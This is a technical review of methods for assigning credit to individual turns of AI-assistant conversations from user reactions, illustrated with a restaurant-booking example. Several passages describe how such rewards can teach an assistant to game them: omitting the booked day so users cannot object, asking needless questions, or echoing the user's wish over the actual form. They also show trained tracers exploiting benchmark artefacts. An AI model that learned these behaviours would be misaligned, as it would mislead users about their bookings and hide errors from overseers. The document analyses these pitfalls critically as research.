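### Scoring reactions in FACA

Zhao and colleagues use the customer's next message to judge the assistant's previous turn in customer service conversations. Their method, feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA), combines scores for the customer's reactions with an ordinary reward for the final outcome. A language model plays the customer. After each conversation, a program checks whether the assistant left the database in the correct state, and the outcome is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise.

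Whenever the simulated customer writes a message, it also chooses a label for what the message does. The assistant sees only the message. After the conversation, FACA converts the label into a score for the preceding assistant turn:

| Customer's reaction | Score |
|---|---|
| Confirms a proposal, gives information the assistant asked for, or ends the conversation with the goal met | +1 |
| Is vague, or the label is unreadable | 0 |
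| Asks for clarification, challenges a solution, or changes their mind | −1 |

The assistant attempts each task in eight parallel conversations, and FACA compares the reactions at the same turn number. If f is the score in one conversation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across the conversations that got that far, the reaction advantage is

(f − μ) / σ.

Suppose that after turn 1, six of the eight customers give the information the assistant asked for and two ask what it means. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the turn gets +0.58 in those six conversations and −1.73 in the other two. If all eight customers react the same way, the turn gets zero in every conversation.

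FACA then adds half of this number to the outcome advantage, which it calculates as in GRPO and broadcasts to every turn:

credit = outcome advantage + 0.5 × reaction advantage.

Matching turns by number is a rough approximation. By turn 5, one conversation may have reached the payment while another is still identifying the customer. Zhao and colleagues match turns this way because parallel conversations rarely reach exactly the same state.

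Reactions are most obviously useful when the assistant succeeds in every conversation in a group of parallel conversations, or fails in every one. This happened in 39% of groups for the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model and 31% for the 14B model. The outcome advantage in these groups is zero for every turn, but the reactions may still differ. The experiments don't show how much of FACA's improvement came from these groups.

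### Gains and controls

To measure the effect of the reaction scores, Zhao and colleagues trained the same models with and without them, using the same simulator, tasks and settings. They trained each version three times and tested the models on nine sets of customer-service tasks. FACA raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8B model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the 14B model.

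Much of this gain comes from two of the nine sets, in which customers have trouble with their phones. The 14B model's success rate on these telecom tasks rose from 26% to 84% in one set and from 51% to 83% in the other. On the other seven sets, the average gain was 2.7 points for the 8B model and only 0.4 for the 14B model, and some retail scores fell. Training included only airline and retail tasks, so the telecom result at least shows that the benefit can carry over to a new kind of task.

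Controls tested whether the reactions had to be matched to the right turns. Each row of the table reports a single training run of the 8B model.

| Reaction scores | Average of nine sets | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| None, outcome only | 34.7 | 30.3 |
| Correctly aligned, weight 0.5 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Correctly aligned, weight 0.1 | 36.8 | 45.6 |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| Randomised | 32.7 | 26.3 |
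| Correctly aligned, sign reversed | 15.1 | 17.1 |

The shifted run, which attached real reactions to neighbouring turns, is the most informative. The gain disappeared, which rules out the explanation that any variation between turns would have helped. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the outcome-only and FACA runs, the averages had standard deviations of 0.3 and 1.0 points, so the 5.5-point gap between aligned and shifted reactions is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gaps between shifted, randomised and absent reactions could be due to chance. The shifted run also left some banking tasks unfinished, which counted as failures, but none of the 8B models solved more than about 4% of those tasks, so the omission lowered its average by less than half a point.

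The simulator makes the problem easier than real users would. It has access to the customer's goal, and its instructions define "confirm" as agreeing with the right action and "challenge" as pushing back on a wrong proposal. Real customers' messages don't come with these labels. The experiment also used a database check as the outcome, so it doesn't show how reaction scores would combine with a late rating from a user.

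Even with perfect labels, the scores can be wrong. An assistant earns +1 for asking an unnecessary question if the customer answers it, and −1 for a correct refusal if the customer argues. In a repeat run with complete records, 76% of reactions were positive and only 9% were negative. Nearly half of the positive reactions were answers to something the assistant had asked. The final outcome has to stop the assistant from simply asking more questions, which is one reason FACA gives the reactions limited weight.

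A judge model can replace the simulator's labels. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that reads each assistant action together with the user message or tool result that follows. The judge scores each action +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. This works on ordinary text, although the users in the paper's personal-assistant tests were simulated too. A judge also repeats the user's mistakes, for example by rewarding failed work because the user sincerely gave thanks for it.

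### The booking's objection arrives three turns late

We can apply FACA to the ten restaurant bookings from earlier. Eight had no fault, and in the other two the assistant recorded the wrong day at turn 2. None of the users can see the booking form, so all ten react in the same way to turns 1 to 4. Because the reactions are identical, FACA gives these turns zero credit, even turn 2 in the two faulty bookings.

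After turn 5, eight users are content (+1) and two object (−1). The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so reading out "Thursday" gets (−1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = −2. No message follows the repair in turn 6, so it gets no reaction credit. For the repaired booking, using the users' ratings as the outcome, the result is:

| Turn | Outcome advantage | Half the reaction advantage | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
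| 1: asks for the details | −1.46 | 0 | −1.46 |
| 2: silently records Thursday | −1.46 | 0 | −1.46 |
| 3 and 4: lists restaurants, books the table | −1.46 | 0 | −1.46 |
| 5: reads out the confirmation | −1.46 | −1 | −2.46 |
| 6: apologises and rebooks | −1.46 | 0 | −1.46 |

Turn 5, which revealed the fault, gets the most blame. Turn 2, which caused it, gets no more than a routine question.

This does little harm if the assistant always reads out the confirmation, because there is no other reply for a penalty to shift probability towards. But if the assistant sometimes writes "All done!" without naming the day, users have no reason to object, so that reply earns +1 every time. Reading out the day earns +1 in 80% of bookings and −1 in 20%, an average of 0.6. The reactions therefore train the assistant to leave out the day, and collecting more of them makes it learn this more reliably.

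Ratings wouldn't correct this, because they also miss hidden errors. A final database check, like the one in FACA, would have the opposite effect, because it would count every uncorrected booking as a failure.

### Learning from the wording of a reply

A score of −1 leaves out most of what a user wrote. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the whole message in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Their method is a form of self-distillation in which the model scores its own reply twice, before and after seeing the user's response.

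Write x for the conversation up to the reply, y for the reply and o for the user's next message. The model first calculates the probability of each token of y, given x. The trainer then adds o to the prompt, with an instruction to use this future message as a guide, and the model calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again. It doesn't write a new reply. The credit for token i is the log-ratio

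Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ].

A token gets positive credit if the user's message makes it more probable and negative credit if the message makes it less probable. Training then uses these credits in a policy gradient step. On average, this is equivalent to pulling the model's original probabilities towards those it assigns after seeing the user's message.

One of their examples is a user who asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies, "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and 0.03 when the model is also given the complaint. The comma's credit is log(0.03 / 0.6) = −3.0. If the probability of "YES" stays at 0.7, its credit is zero. Training then discourages the explanation but not the answer, whereas a single −1 for the whole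 reply would discourage both.

The instruction in the prompt is essential. A complaint is most likely to follow the reply that provoked it, so a model that used the complaint only to infer what it had written would assign "YES, water is wet" a higher probability. Training would then reinforce the mistake. The method works only if the model treats the message as advice on how to reply better. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude from their results that smaller and less thoroughly trained models do this less reliably.

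The researchers trained on WildChat, which contains real conversations with the older OpenAI models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Most experiments used WildFeedback, a subset of conversations in which users complained, corrected something or otherwise gave feedback. It supplied 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 replies that had a follow-up. For comparison, they also trained the 8B model on an equally large random sample of WildChat.

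| Benchmark | 4B model before | 4B, selected | 8B model before | 8B, selected | 8B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (maths and coding) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
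| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The method improved helpfulness and instruction-following in every case. Scores clearly dropped only on the hard maths and coding prompts, where the smaller model fell from 9.0 to 7.8 and the larger one, trained on random conversations, fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Two Olmo models improved slightly or stayed level on every benchmark.

The models were scoring replies that other models had written, which makes the gains more surprising. Copying those replies doesn't explain the gains, because when the researchers trained the 4B model simply to imitate them, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. But the benchmarks mostly test single replies, and the experiments didn't include a version that gave every turn the same credit, so the results provide little evidence about whether self-distillation divides credit well in a long conversation.

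### Irrelevant replies and new wishes

Users often move on without reacting. FACA's labels have no category for this, and a judge forced to choose a score might read approval or annoyance into a change of topic. Self-distillation doesn't require choosing a label or score. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the model drafted an email and the user's next message was "What is 27*4?" The credit was close to zero for every token because the question had almost no effect on how the model would write the email. When a user instead asked for a more formal version of a draft, casual words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative credit.

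The evidence is a small set of illustrative conversations. In some cases where the user's next message changed the subject, the credit was slightly positive, as if the user had mildly approved of the previous turn. The method also doesn't distinguish corrections from new requests. If a user asks for a casual email and then wants a formal one for somebody else, the casual words in the first draft get negative credit even though the user asked for them.

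In the restaurant booking, assigning precise credit to words makes the misplaced blame more dangerous. "Go ahead" contains no information about the day, so recording Thursday in turn 2 gets credit near zero. After turn 5, the user objects that they said Tuesday. With that message in the prompt, the word "Thursday" in the confirmation becomes much less probable and gets strong negative credit. But the form says Thursday, and the assistant was right to read it out. Training on this credit could teach the assistant to tell users the day they asked for, even if the form has a different one.

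*OpenClaw-RL* uses self-distillation more selectively. If the next message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses it into a short hint, and the model re-scores its reply with the hint in the prompt. A message like "thanks, looks good" contributes only its +1 score. *MIMESIS* (2026) extends the idea to a simulated user's private thoughts, which it turns into coaching notes on individual replies. The notes could include dissatisfaction that the user never expressed, but only because a simulated user's thoughts can be read.

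### Predicting a reaction

The last turn of a conversation has no next message, and neither does a reply that the assistant considered but didn't send. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) fills the gap by predicting how a user would react. A language model reads the conversation and the reply, then calculates how probable various ready-made reactions would be. The score is

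(average log-probability of positive reactions) − (average log-probability of negative reactions).

The researchers wrote ten positive and ten negative reactions for each of three qualities. For understanding, one pair is "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!"

Averaged over eight collections of paired replies, the score picked the preferred reply 66% of the time. It was right 55% of the time using only the positive reactions and 58% using only the negative ones, not much better than chance. The researchers then had Llama 3 8B write several replies to each prompt and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one. Llama's score on AlpacaEval rose from 28.7 to 33.2. The same procedure lowered Qwen2 7B's score from 29.7 to 28.8, but Qwen2 reached 34.3 when a model fine-tuned on written feedback scored the replies.

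A predicted reaction contains no new information about what this user thought, but it might help when the user can't see an error. For example, a scoring model that reads the booking form might expect a complaint after turn 2, even though the real user cheerfully said to go ahead. The experiments didn't test hidden errors like this, and a model that predicts users accurately should predict the cheerful reply.

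### Credit from changes in mood

In emotional support, the user's reaction is itself the result that matters. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, have a simulated user keep two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the assistant. After each assistant turn, the simulator updates both. The reward for the turn is

½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (rise in relationship / 100).

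The method subtracts the conversation's average turn reward from each turn's reward, multiplies the result by 15 and adds it to the outcome advantage. Since the adjusted rewards sum to zero, they move credit between turns without changing the conversation's total.

An 8B model improved from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale where 0 means that the user ends the conversation as they began it. It reached −4.9 when trained on only the final outcome, and +10.0 when trained without subtracting the average. The model that reached +22.4 scored +16.6 with a different simulator, so part of its gain was specific to the simulated user it had trained with.

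Suppose the restaurant user's negative emotion rises by 40 points on hearing "Thursday" and their relationship score falls by 20. The repair then undoes half of each change. The turn rewards are 0 for turns 1 to 4, −0.30 for turn 5 and +0.15 for turn 6, and their average is −0.025. After the adjustment and the outcome advantage of −1.46, turn 5 gets −5.6 and turn 6 gets +1.2. Unlike in FACA, the repair earns positive credit, because the method measures how the user feels afterward. But turn 2 gets −1.1, which is less blame than the outcome alone would give it.

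*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is designed to capture delayed effects. A judge model tracks how far the user is from feeling fully supported, and each turn's immediate reward is the reduction in that distance. The method also adds up the rewards from that turn onward, discounting each later one by a further 5%. It compares these sums at the same turn number across parallel conversations, compares the immediate rewards across all turns, and averages the two results. On a test of long support conversations, an 8B model improved from 13.3 to 41.5 out of 100, while training on each conversation's total reward raised it to 33.7. A 32B model improved from 68.9 to 84.2, compared with 73.6 for training on total reward.

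This kind of sum does give turn 2 of the booking some blame for the later objection. With the mood rewards from above, its discounted sum is −0.135. But the sum for turn 1, which only asked for the details, is −0.128. Passing later reactions back to all earlier turns assigns blame to the faulty turn, but loses most of the ability to distinguish it from the others.

Both methods need a reliable reading of the user's state after every turn. Zhang and colleagues call this their main limitation, because such detailed feedback is hard to get outside a simulator.

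### When the next message is informative

Zhao and colleagues suggest that FACA helped most with telecom tasks because customers could see the results of the assistant's instructions. The assistant had to ask customers to check or change settings on their own phones, and they reported what happened. In one conversation, a customer with slow data looks up the network setting and answers that it is on "2G only", which directly shows what the assistant's last instruction achieved. In airline and retail tasks, more of the work takes place in a database that the customer never sees.

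This explanation is plausible but unproven. In one telecom set, Zhao and colleagues compared a single pair of trained 14B models and found 73 tasks that only the FACA model solved. In 68 of them, the other model had reached its error limit. In the one failed conversation they examined in detail, that model had repeatedly tried to operate the customer's phone itself. The FACA model also made such attempts but recovered better, and the comparison doesn't show that reaction credit was the reason.

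In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured more directly what is missed by judging an action only from the next response. They trained a 4B model on retail customer service by self-distillation and varied what the model saw when it re-scored its actions. The untrained model solved 27.2% of tasks. Training with only the response immediately after each action, usually a tool result, raised this to 30.4%. When the model also saw the final outcome and a short diagnosis of each action, written with knowledge of the whole conversation, it reached 34.9%. The first two figures come from single runs, but the same ordering held for a larger model and for other tasks.

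One of their examples explains part of the gap. The model invented a customer's identity details and used them to search for an account, and the system replied only "user not found". When that reply was the only feedback, most of the correction fell on the invented details. The diagnosis moved it to the decision to use that search tool.

Adjacency works well when the next message shows a consequence of the previous turn. A user who runs a suggested command and pastes the error message, or reads a draft and asks for a shorter one, is reacting to something the assistant just did and the user can judge. Adjacency works badly when the turn changed something the user couldn't see, or when advice takes days to prove right or wrong. A trainer can check each turn against the record of what the user could see, and treat "go ahead" after an invisible form entry as no evidence instead of as approval.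 Turn 2 of the booking would then get no credit, but the objection would still count against turn 5.

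## Tracing a late complaint back to the faulty turn

In the restaurant booking, the user objects after turn 5, so penalising the turn just before the complaint would punish an accurate confirmation and miss the wrong entry in turn 2. A trainer has to work backwards from the complaint to find turn 2. This is easier if the user wrote "I said Tuesday" than if they wrote only "this is wrong", because the first complaint identifies the error.

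### Complaints that name the fault

"I said Tuesday" contains a claim that a trainer can check. A language model can rewrite it in a form that is easy to compare with the log, such as "the user asked for day = Tuesday", and then look for the user message that supports it. In the booking, that message is the user's reply to turn 1. This check matters because users misremember, and if the user had typed "Thursday", no assistant turn would be at fault. If the claim holds, the model lists every later assistant turn, including tool calls, that conflicts with it.

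| Turn | Conflict with "Tuesday" | Where the wrong day came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Form says Thursday | Nowhere earlier: the user had just said Tuesday |
| 3 | Lists restaurants with tables on Thursday | The form |
| 4 | Books Thursday | The form |
| 5 | Reads out Thursday | The booking |

Four turns conflict with the claim, but turns 3 to 5 inherited the fault, repeating wrong information from an earlier turn. The last column distinguishes them from turn 2.

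In long runs with many tool calls, finding the source of a wrong value requires a separate analysis. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model build a graph of which steps used the output of which earlier steps. The model then marks steps that may violate the task, and follows each suspicious value back to its source and forward to its effects. In one example, several AI agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent fetched a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The missing film was in the table, so the error entered at step 16. If the table had lacked the film, the source would have been step 12.

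*FALAT* (2026) uses a finer set of labels. A step can be the root cause, pass on an earlier error, merely show that error, or contain a separate error that isn't enough to cause the failure. The method also involves asking whether correcting that step alone would make the final answer correct.

That question alone doesn't single out turn 2, because the booking would also have been right if, at turn 4, the assistant had compared the form with the user's message and booked Tuesday. Deng and colleagues therefore look for the earliest wrong step whose correction would make the run succeed. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly locates the failure at the first point where a failed run departs from a successful one, and treats later errors as consequences. When an agent gets stuck in a loop, the method attributes the failure to the step that entered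 the loop.

Picking the earliest error is one convention. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) instead picks the mistake that best explains the bad outcome, even if it isn't the first. If the assistant had misspelled the user's name in turn 1 and recorded the wrong day in turn 2, the first mistake would be harmless. A trainer may also want to change more than one turn. Turn 2 introduced the error, but turn 4 would also be better if the assistant checked the form before booking.

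### Complaints that only reject the result

When a user says only "This is wrong", the trainer has no specific claim to look up. The price, the area or the day could be wrong, or the user may simply dislike the restaurant. LOCI, the method in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026), treats each requirement that the assistant records as a constraint on a list of options. Once the assistant records Thursday, every option on another day drops out. If the user rejects the final proposal, the option they wanted may have dropped out earlier. For each option the user might have wanted, LOCI works out which recorded requirements would have to be wrong.

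Every option x starts with a prior weight, which is usually the same for all. For each recorded constraint i, LOCI multiplies the weight by

- ρᵢ if x satisfies the constraint,
- (1 − ρᵢ) × qᵢ(x) if it doesn't.

Here ρᵢ is the assumed probability that the assistant recorded the requirement correctly, and qᵢ(x) is the probability of this particular wrong entry if the user wanted x and the assistant made an error. The rejected option gets a weight of zero. Dividing the weights by their total gives a belief b(x), the probability that the user wanted x. The score of constraint i is then

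cᵢ = Σ b(x), summed over the options that constraint i excludes.

This is the probability that the constraint excluded what the user really wanted.

If exactly one constraint is wrong, the scores reduce to counting. Suppose that the assistant had recorded the day, the price and the area in three separate turns. (In the original booking, turn 2 filled in the whole form, and the same calculation would rank the entries within that turn.) The options are combinations of a restaurant and a day with a free table. Dropping only the day makes 6 new options possible, dropping only the price makes 3 possible, and dropping only the area makes 1 possible. The user must have wanted one of these ten. If all options are equally likely and all entries equally reliable, the probabilities are:

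| Recorded requirement | Options that it alone excludes | Probability that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Day: Thursday | 6 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Price: cheap | 3 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| Area: centre | 1 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

The full method also allows for several wrong entries, or none. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and q is 1, so each violated requirement divides an option's weight by nine. Suppose also that one other cheap, central restaurant has a table on Thursday, and that nine options violate both the day and the price.

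| What would have to be wrong | Options | Relative weight of each | Belief in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Day only | 6 | 1/9 | 0.30 |
| Price only | 3 | 1/9 | 0.15 |
| Area only | 1 | 1/9 | 0.05 |
| Day and price | 9 | 1/81 | 0.05 |

The day's score is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, the price's is 0.20 and the area's is 0.05. They add up to 0.6, the expected number of wrong entries. The day is still the entry most likely to be wrong, but there is now a 45% chance that the form was right and the user wanted the other restaurant.

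Both calculations depend heavily on what is available. If only one table were free on another day instead of six, counting would give the day a probability of 1/5 and the price 3/5. Neither calculation uses what the user said about the day, but a trainer can account for it by varying ρ between entries. For example, a language model could compare each entry with the user's message and lower ρ where they disagree. Setting ρ to 0.5 for the day raises the day's score in the second calculation from 0.35 to 0.83. In their experiments, Morosini and colleagues gave every recorded requirement the same ρ.

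### How often LOCI finds the fault

The test closest to the restaurant booking uses MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which people look for hotels, restaurants and attractions. Morosini and colleagues took 346 of these conversations and planted errors by changing recorded values at random, for example from "east" to "west". They call everything the assistant records in one exchange an update, and gave each update a 10% to 50% chance of containing an error. The table shows how often the update each method ranked most suspicious contained an error.

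| Method | Average over all error rates | With 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| LOCI | 75.8% | 67.3% |
| Counting | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First update | 53.0% | 45.7% |
| Random update | 52.8% | 45.9% |
| Last update | 51.3% | 44.9% |

Random choice does well because the failed conversations had only about 2.5 updates on average, of which 1.3 were wrong. LOCI also had an advantage that no developer has with real users, because its ρ matched the true error rate and its q matched how the researchers had planted the errors.

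In longer conversations, whether LOCI or counting works better depends on how common errors are. Morosini and colleagues had an assistant identify a hidden animal, food, object or place by asking yes-or-no questions. With a single planted error per conversation, counting scored 73.7% and LOCI 71.9%. With a 50% chance of error at each turn, LOCI scored 74.4% and counting 62.8%. Counting may be good enough for an assistant that rarely misrecords anything.

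The scores also indicate how far to trust the ranking. In the question game, the top-ranked update was actually wrong more often when its score was higher.

In another version of the game, Llama 3.1 8B played both the assistant and the user and made its own mistakes. Nobody knew in advance which updates were wrong, so another language model, Fable 5, labeled them in 20 failed conversations. The update that LOCI ranked most likely to be wrong was labeled wrong in 15 of the 20, compared with 9 for the last update and 4 for the update chosen by counting. The sample is small, but it is the only direct check on errors that nobody planted.

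### Keeping, checking or dropping a suspect

LOCI was built to repair a conversation while the user is still in it. After a rejection, it takes the update with the highest score. If that score is below a lower threshold, it keeps the update and continues the conversation. If the score is above an upper threshold, it drops the update without asking, and if the score is between the two, it checks with the user. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the day's score of 0.35 would lead LOCI to ask, "Did you want Thursday?"

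Checking an update adds one exchange for the user. Dropping it adds none at first, but if the update was right, the assistant has to relearn it. The table gives the average number of extra exchanges before the assistant proposed the right option.

| Strategy | Question game, natural errors | MultiWOZ, planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Check every update, latest first | 20.2 | 3.5 |
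| LOCI, always check | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| LOCI, always drop | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| LOCI, with thresholds | 8.1 | 2.6 |

On MultiWOZ, always dropping worked best because a single question restores a lost requirement. In the question game with planted errors, where lost information was harder to recover, always dropping took 30.2 exchanges, compared with 10.0 for using thresholds.

The check also helps with training. If the user answers "No, Tuesday", the originally vague complaint now identifies the fault, and the trainer no longer has to rely on probabilities. A trainer working from old logs can't ask the user, so the nearest substitute is to leave out conversations in which no update has a high score.

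### Why the model that erred is a poor detective

The simplest alternative is to ask the assistant what went wrong. Morosini and colleagues tried this in the question game. They gave Llama 3.1 8B its own questions, the answers and the options left after each update, and had it rank the updates by how likely they were to be wrong. Checking the updates in that order took 21.2 extra exchanges on average, compared with 12.5 for LOCI's order. Random order took 21.9 in the main experiment, so the model's ranking was barely better than chance.

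Morosini and colleagues suggest that the false belief that caused a model's mistake also keeps the model from finding it. A model that wrongly classes an animal as flightless will rule it out during the game and see no error when it reviews that step. This is plausible, but Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and the experiment did not test another model of that size in the detective role. Llama may therefore have failed more because of its limited general ability than because it had made the errors itself. Either way, a trainer should not assume that an assistant can find the errors in its own transcript.

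### What LOCI takes for granted

LOCI assumes that the user wants the same thing throughout the conversation. If the user asked for Thursday and later preferred Tuesday, LOCI would flag the Thursday entry as a possible error, even though it was correct when the assistant made it. The MultiWOZ test avoided this problem by cutting off each conversation before the user revised or withdrew a requirement.

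It also needs a complete list of options. Such a list exists for restaurants and flights, but not for a request to make a letter sound warmer. Morosini and colleagues propose having a language model suggest possible wishes as the conversation goes on, but have not tested this.

Finally, LOCI only checks for recorded requirements that exclude what the user wanted. If the form had listed Tuesday but the assistant had sent Thursday to the booking system, all the recorded requirements would have been right, and LOCI would have searched for the fault in the wrong place. Such cases need a method that examines everything the assistant did.

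### Finding the decisive step in failed agent runs

Research on AI agents offers the best evidence on how well language models can find the faulty turn. The standard test, Who&When, was published in 2025 and contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step in each run. Later that year, *AgenTracer* reported that the reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10% accurate.

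Newer models do much better. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had models read a whole failed run at once and name the decisive step. They used 126 of the Who&When runs and left out 58 hand-designed ones, which differ in format and typical length. Deng and colleagues used all 184 runs and three other models.

| Runs | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | Random step | 11.9% |
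| 126 | GPT-5.5, one reading | 45.2% |
| 126 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, one reading | 45.2–50.0% |
| 184 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, one reading | 14.7–17.9% |
| 184 | The same three models with DeFA | 48.9–52.7% |

Even the best results miss the decisive step about half the time, but many of the misses are close. For the three models that read the run once, accuracy rose to about 46% when Deng and colleagues also accepted the steps on either side of the correct one. With a margin of three steps, DeFA's advantage mostly disappeared. A near miss is still useful to an engineer looking for a bug, because the right step is nearby, but in training it penalizes the wrong action.

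Accuracy looks higher on *Who&When Pro*, a newer collection of 12,326 failed runs. Each was made by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then planting an error, so the faulty step is known exactly. On 300 of these runs, DeFA found the step in up to 80.3% of cases, and a single reading found it in about 70%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the runs with only one agent because results on them were nearly perfect.

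Part of this success may come from traces left by planting the errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of one agent in the collection. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. A rule that blames the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, without using the content of the text. GPT-4.1, which read the runs, was right 58.8% of the time.

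Xu and Gao then trained two small models on the correct answers for these runs, and both scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error and left the error unchanged, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9. The trained models had evidently learned to find where the reasoning stops rather than to recognize an error.

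Another collection, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with natural ones. One method in the table is a simple classifier that uses only the words of the current turn, so it can't compare that turn with anything the user said earlier.

| Method | 108 planted errors | 55 natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

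The tasks also differ, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other agent tasks. Even so, developers who want to know how a tracer will do on real complaints should test it on natural errors. *AgenTracer* reports a more encouraging result for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on replayed runs and planted faults. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18% on Who&When, where the failures are natural.

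A tracer can also score well simply because faults tend to occur at the same position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) measured where the decisive step falls in failed airline and retail runs, with 0 for the first step and 1 for the last. The average was 0.98, so a rule that always picks the last step is hard to beat. In the restaurant booking, the same rule would wrongly pick the apology. A tracer's accuracy means little unless it beats the best fixed-position rule on the developer's own conversations.

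Most of these tests give the tracer the task and the fact that the run failed, but none includes a user complaint. The search should be considerably easier when the user names the fault. If the user only says "this is wrong", the complaint adds little beyond the fact that the run failed.

### Written notes on every turn

A trainer can also have a model comment on each turn in order, then combine the comments once the outcome is known. *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models* (Lin, Lubis and colleagues, 2025) calls its version Reinforced Prompt Optimisation (RPO). After each turn, a language model reads the conversation so far and its own earlier comments, then writes a new comment with its reasons, the emotion it expects from the user, a forecast of success or failure, and a suggestion.

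Earlier notes stay as they are, even if a later turn proves them wrong. Later evidence is recorded in later notes and in a final summary, which combines all the notes with the outcome. Another model then uses the summaries of several conversations to rewrite the assistant's instructions, but the assistant's weights don't change.

One example in the paper closely resembles the restaurant booking. A user asks for a train on Tuesday, and the assistant searches for Sunday. The note on that turn identifies the wrong day, and the final summary includes the rule that the search should always use the day the user gave. The note-writer could catch the error immediately because its input included the database search.

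Lin and colleagues tested RPO on a MultiWOZ booking assistant with simulated users. The figures are averages over five language models that wrote the feedback.

| Feedback used to rewrite the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| One comment on the whole conversation | 56.5% |
| Notes on every turn | 57.5% |
| Notes on every turn, plus earlier instructions and their feedback | 61.9% |

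Most of the gain came from having any written feedback at all. Notes on every turn added only one point, although they made learning faster and steadier at the start. The note-writer also had the user's goal, which a trainer with real conversations would have to infer, and results were worse without the goal.

When Lin and colleagues reversed 40% of the success and failure labels, RPO still improved the assistant almost as much as it did with correct labels. They attribute this to the notes on single turns, which don't depend on the label. This tolerance for wrong labels could help when users thank an assistant for work it hasn't done.

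### Turning the fault into a training signal

The trainer can update the model's weights by penalising only the faulty turn. In the restaurant booking, turn 2 gets −1 and the other turns get 0. Unlike broadcasting, this doesn't penalise the confirmation or the repair, though it doesn't reward the repair either. If the trainer has only each turn's probability of being at fault, as with LOCI, it can divide the penalty in proportion, giving −0.6 to the turn that recorded the day, −0.3 to the one for the price and −0.1 to the one for the area.

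A tracer doesn't have to be perfect for this to work, but errors that keep falling on the same rare, useful turn do far more harm than scattered ones. Suppose 100 of 500 bookings have the wrong day, every affected user complains, and the tracer is right about 76 of them. Recording the wrong day then gets an average of −0.76. If the other 24 penalties all fall on recording the price, which the assistant does correctly in all 500 bookings, that turn gets an average of only −0.05. If they all fall on reading out "Thursday", which happens in 100 bookings, the average is −0.24, and the assistant may learn to leave the day out of its confirmations.

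A penalty also doesn't specify what the model should have done. Making "Thursday" less probable makes every alternative more probable, roughly in proportion to how probable it already was. In the booking, most of the shifted probability goes to Tuesday, because the assistant gets the day right 80% of the time. On a task it usually gets wrong, most of the probability would go to other mistakes.

The alternative is to train on a corrected version of the turn. The trainer cuts the conversation off just before turn 2, has a language model rewrite the turn given the complaint, and gets a form that says Tuesday. The assistant can then learn to imitate the new turn, or learn from the pair by making the corrected turn more probable than the original in the same situation. The two versions differ only in the day, so the training signal is very specific. Morosini and colleagues cite earlier work in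 which language models were bad at finding errors in reasoning but could often correct them once told where the errors were. This suggests that finding the fault is harder than correcting it.

The corrected turn must use only information the assistant had at the time. The user had already said Tuesday, so entering Tuesday is a fair correction. If the user had mentioned the day only in the complaint, the right correction would be to ask for it, and a model trained to enter "Tuesday" instead would learn to guess. The turns after the corrected one must also be removed, because the user was replying to the uncorrected version.

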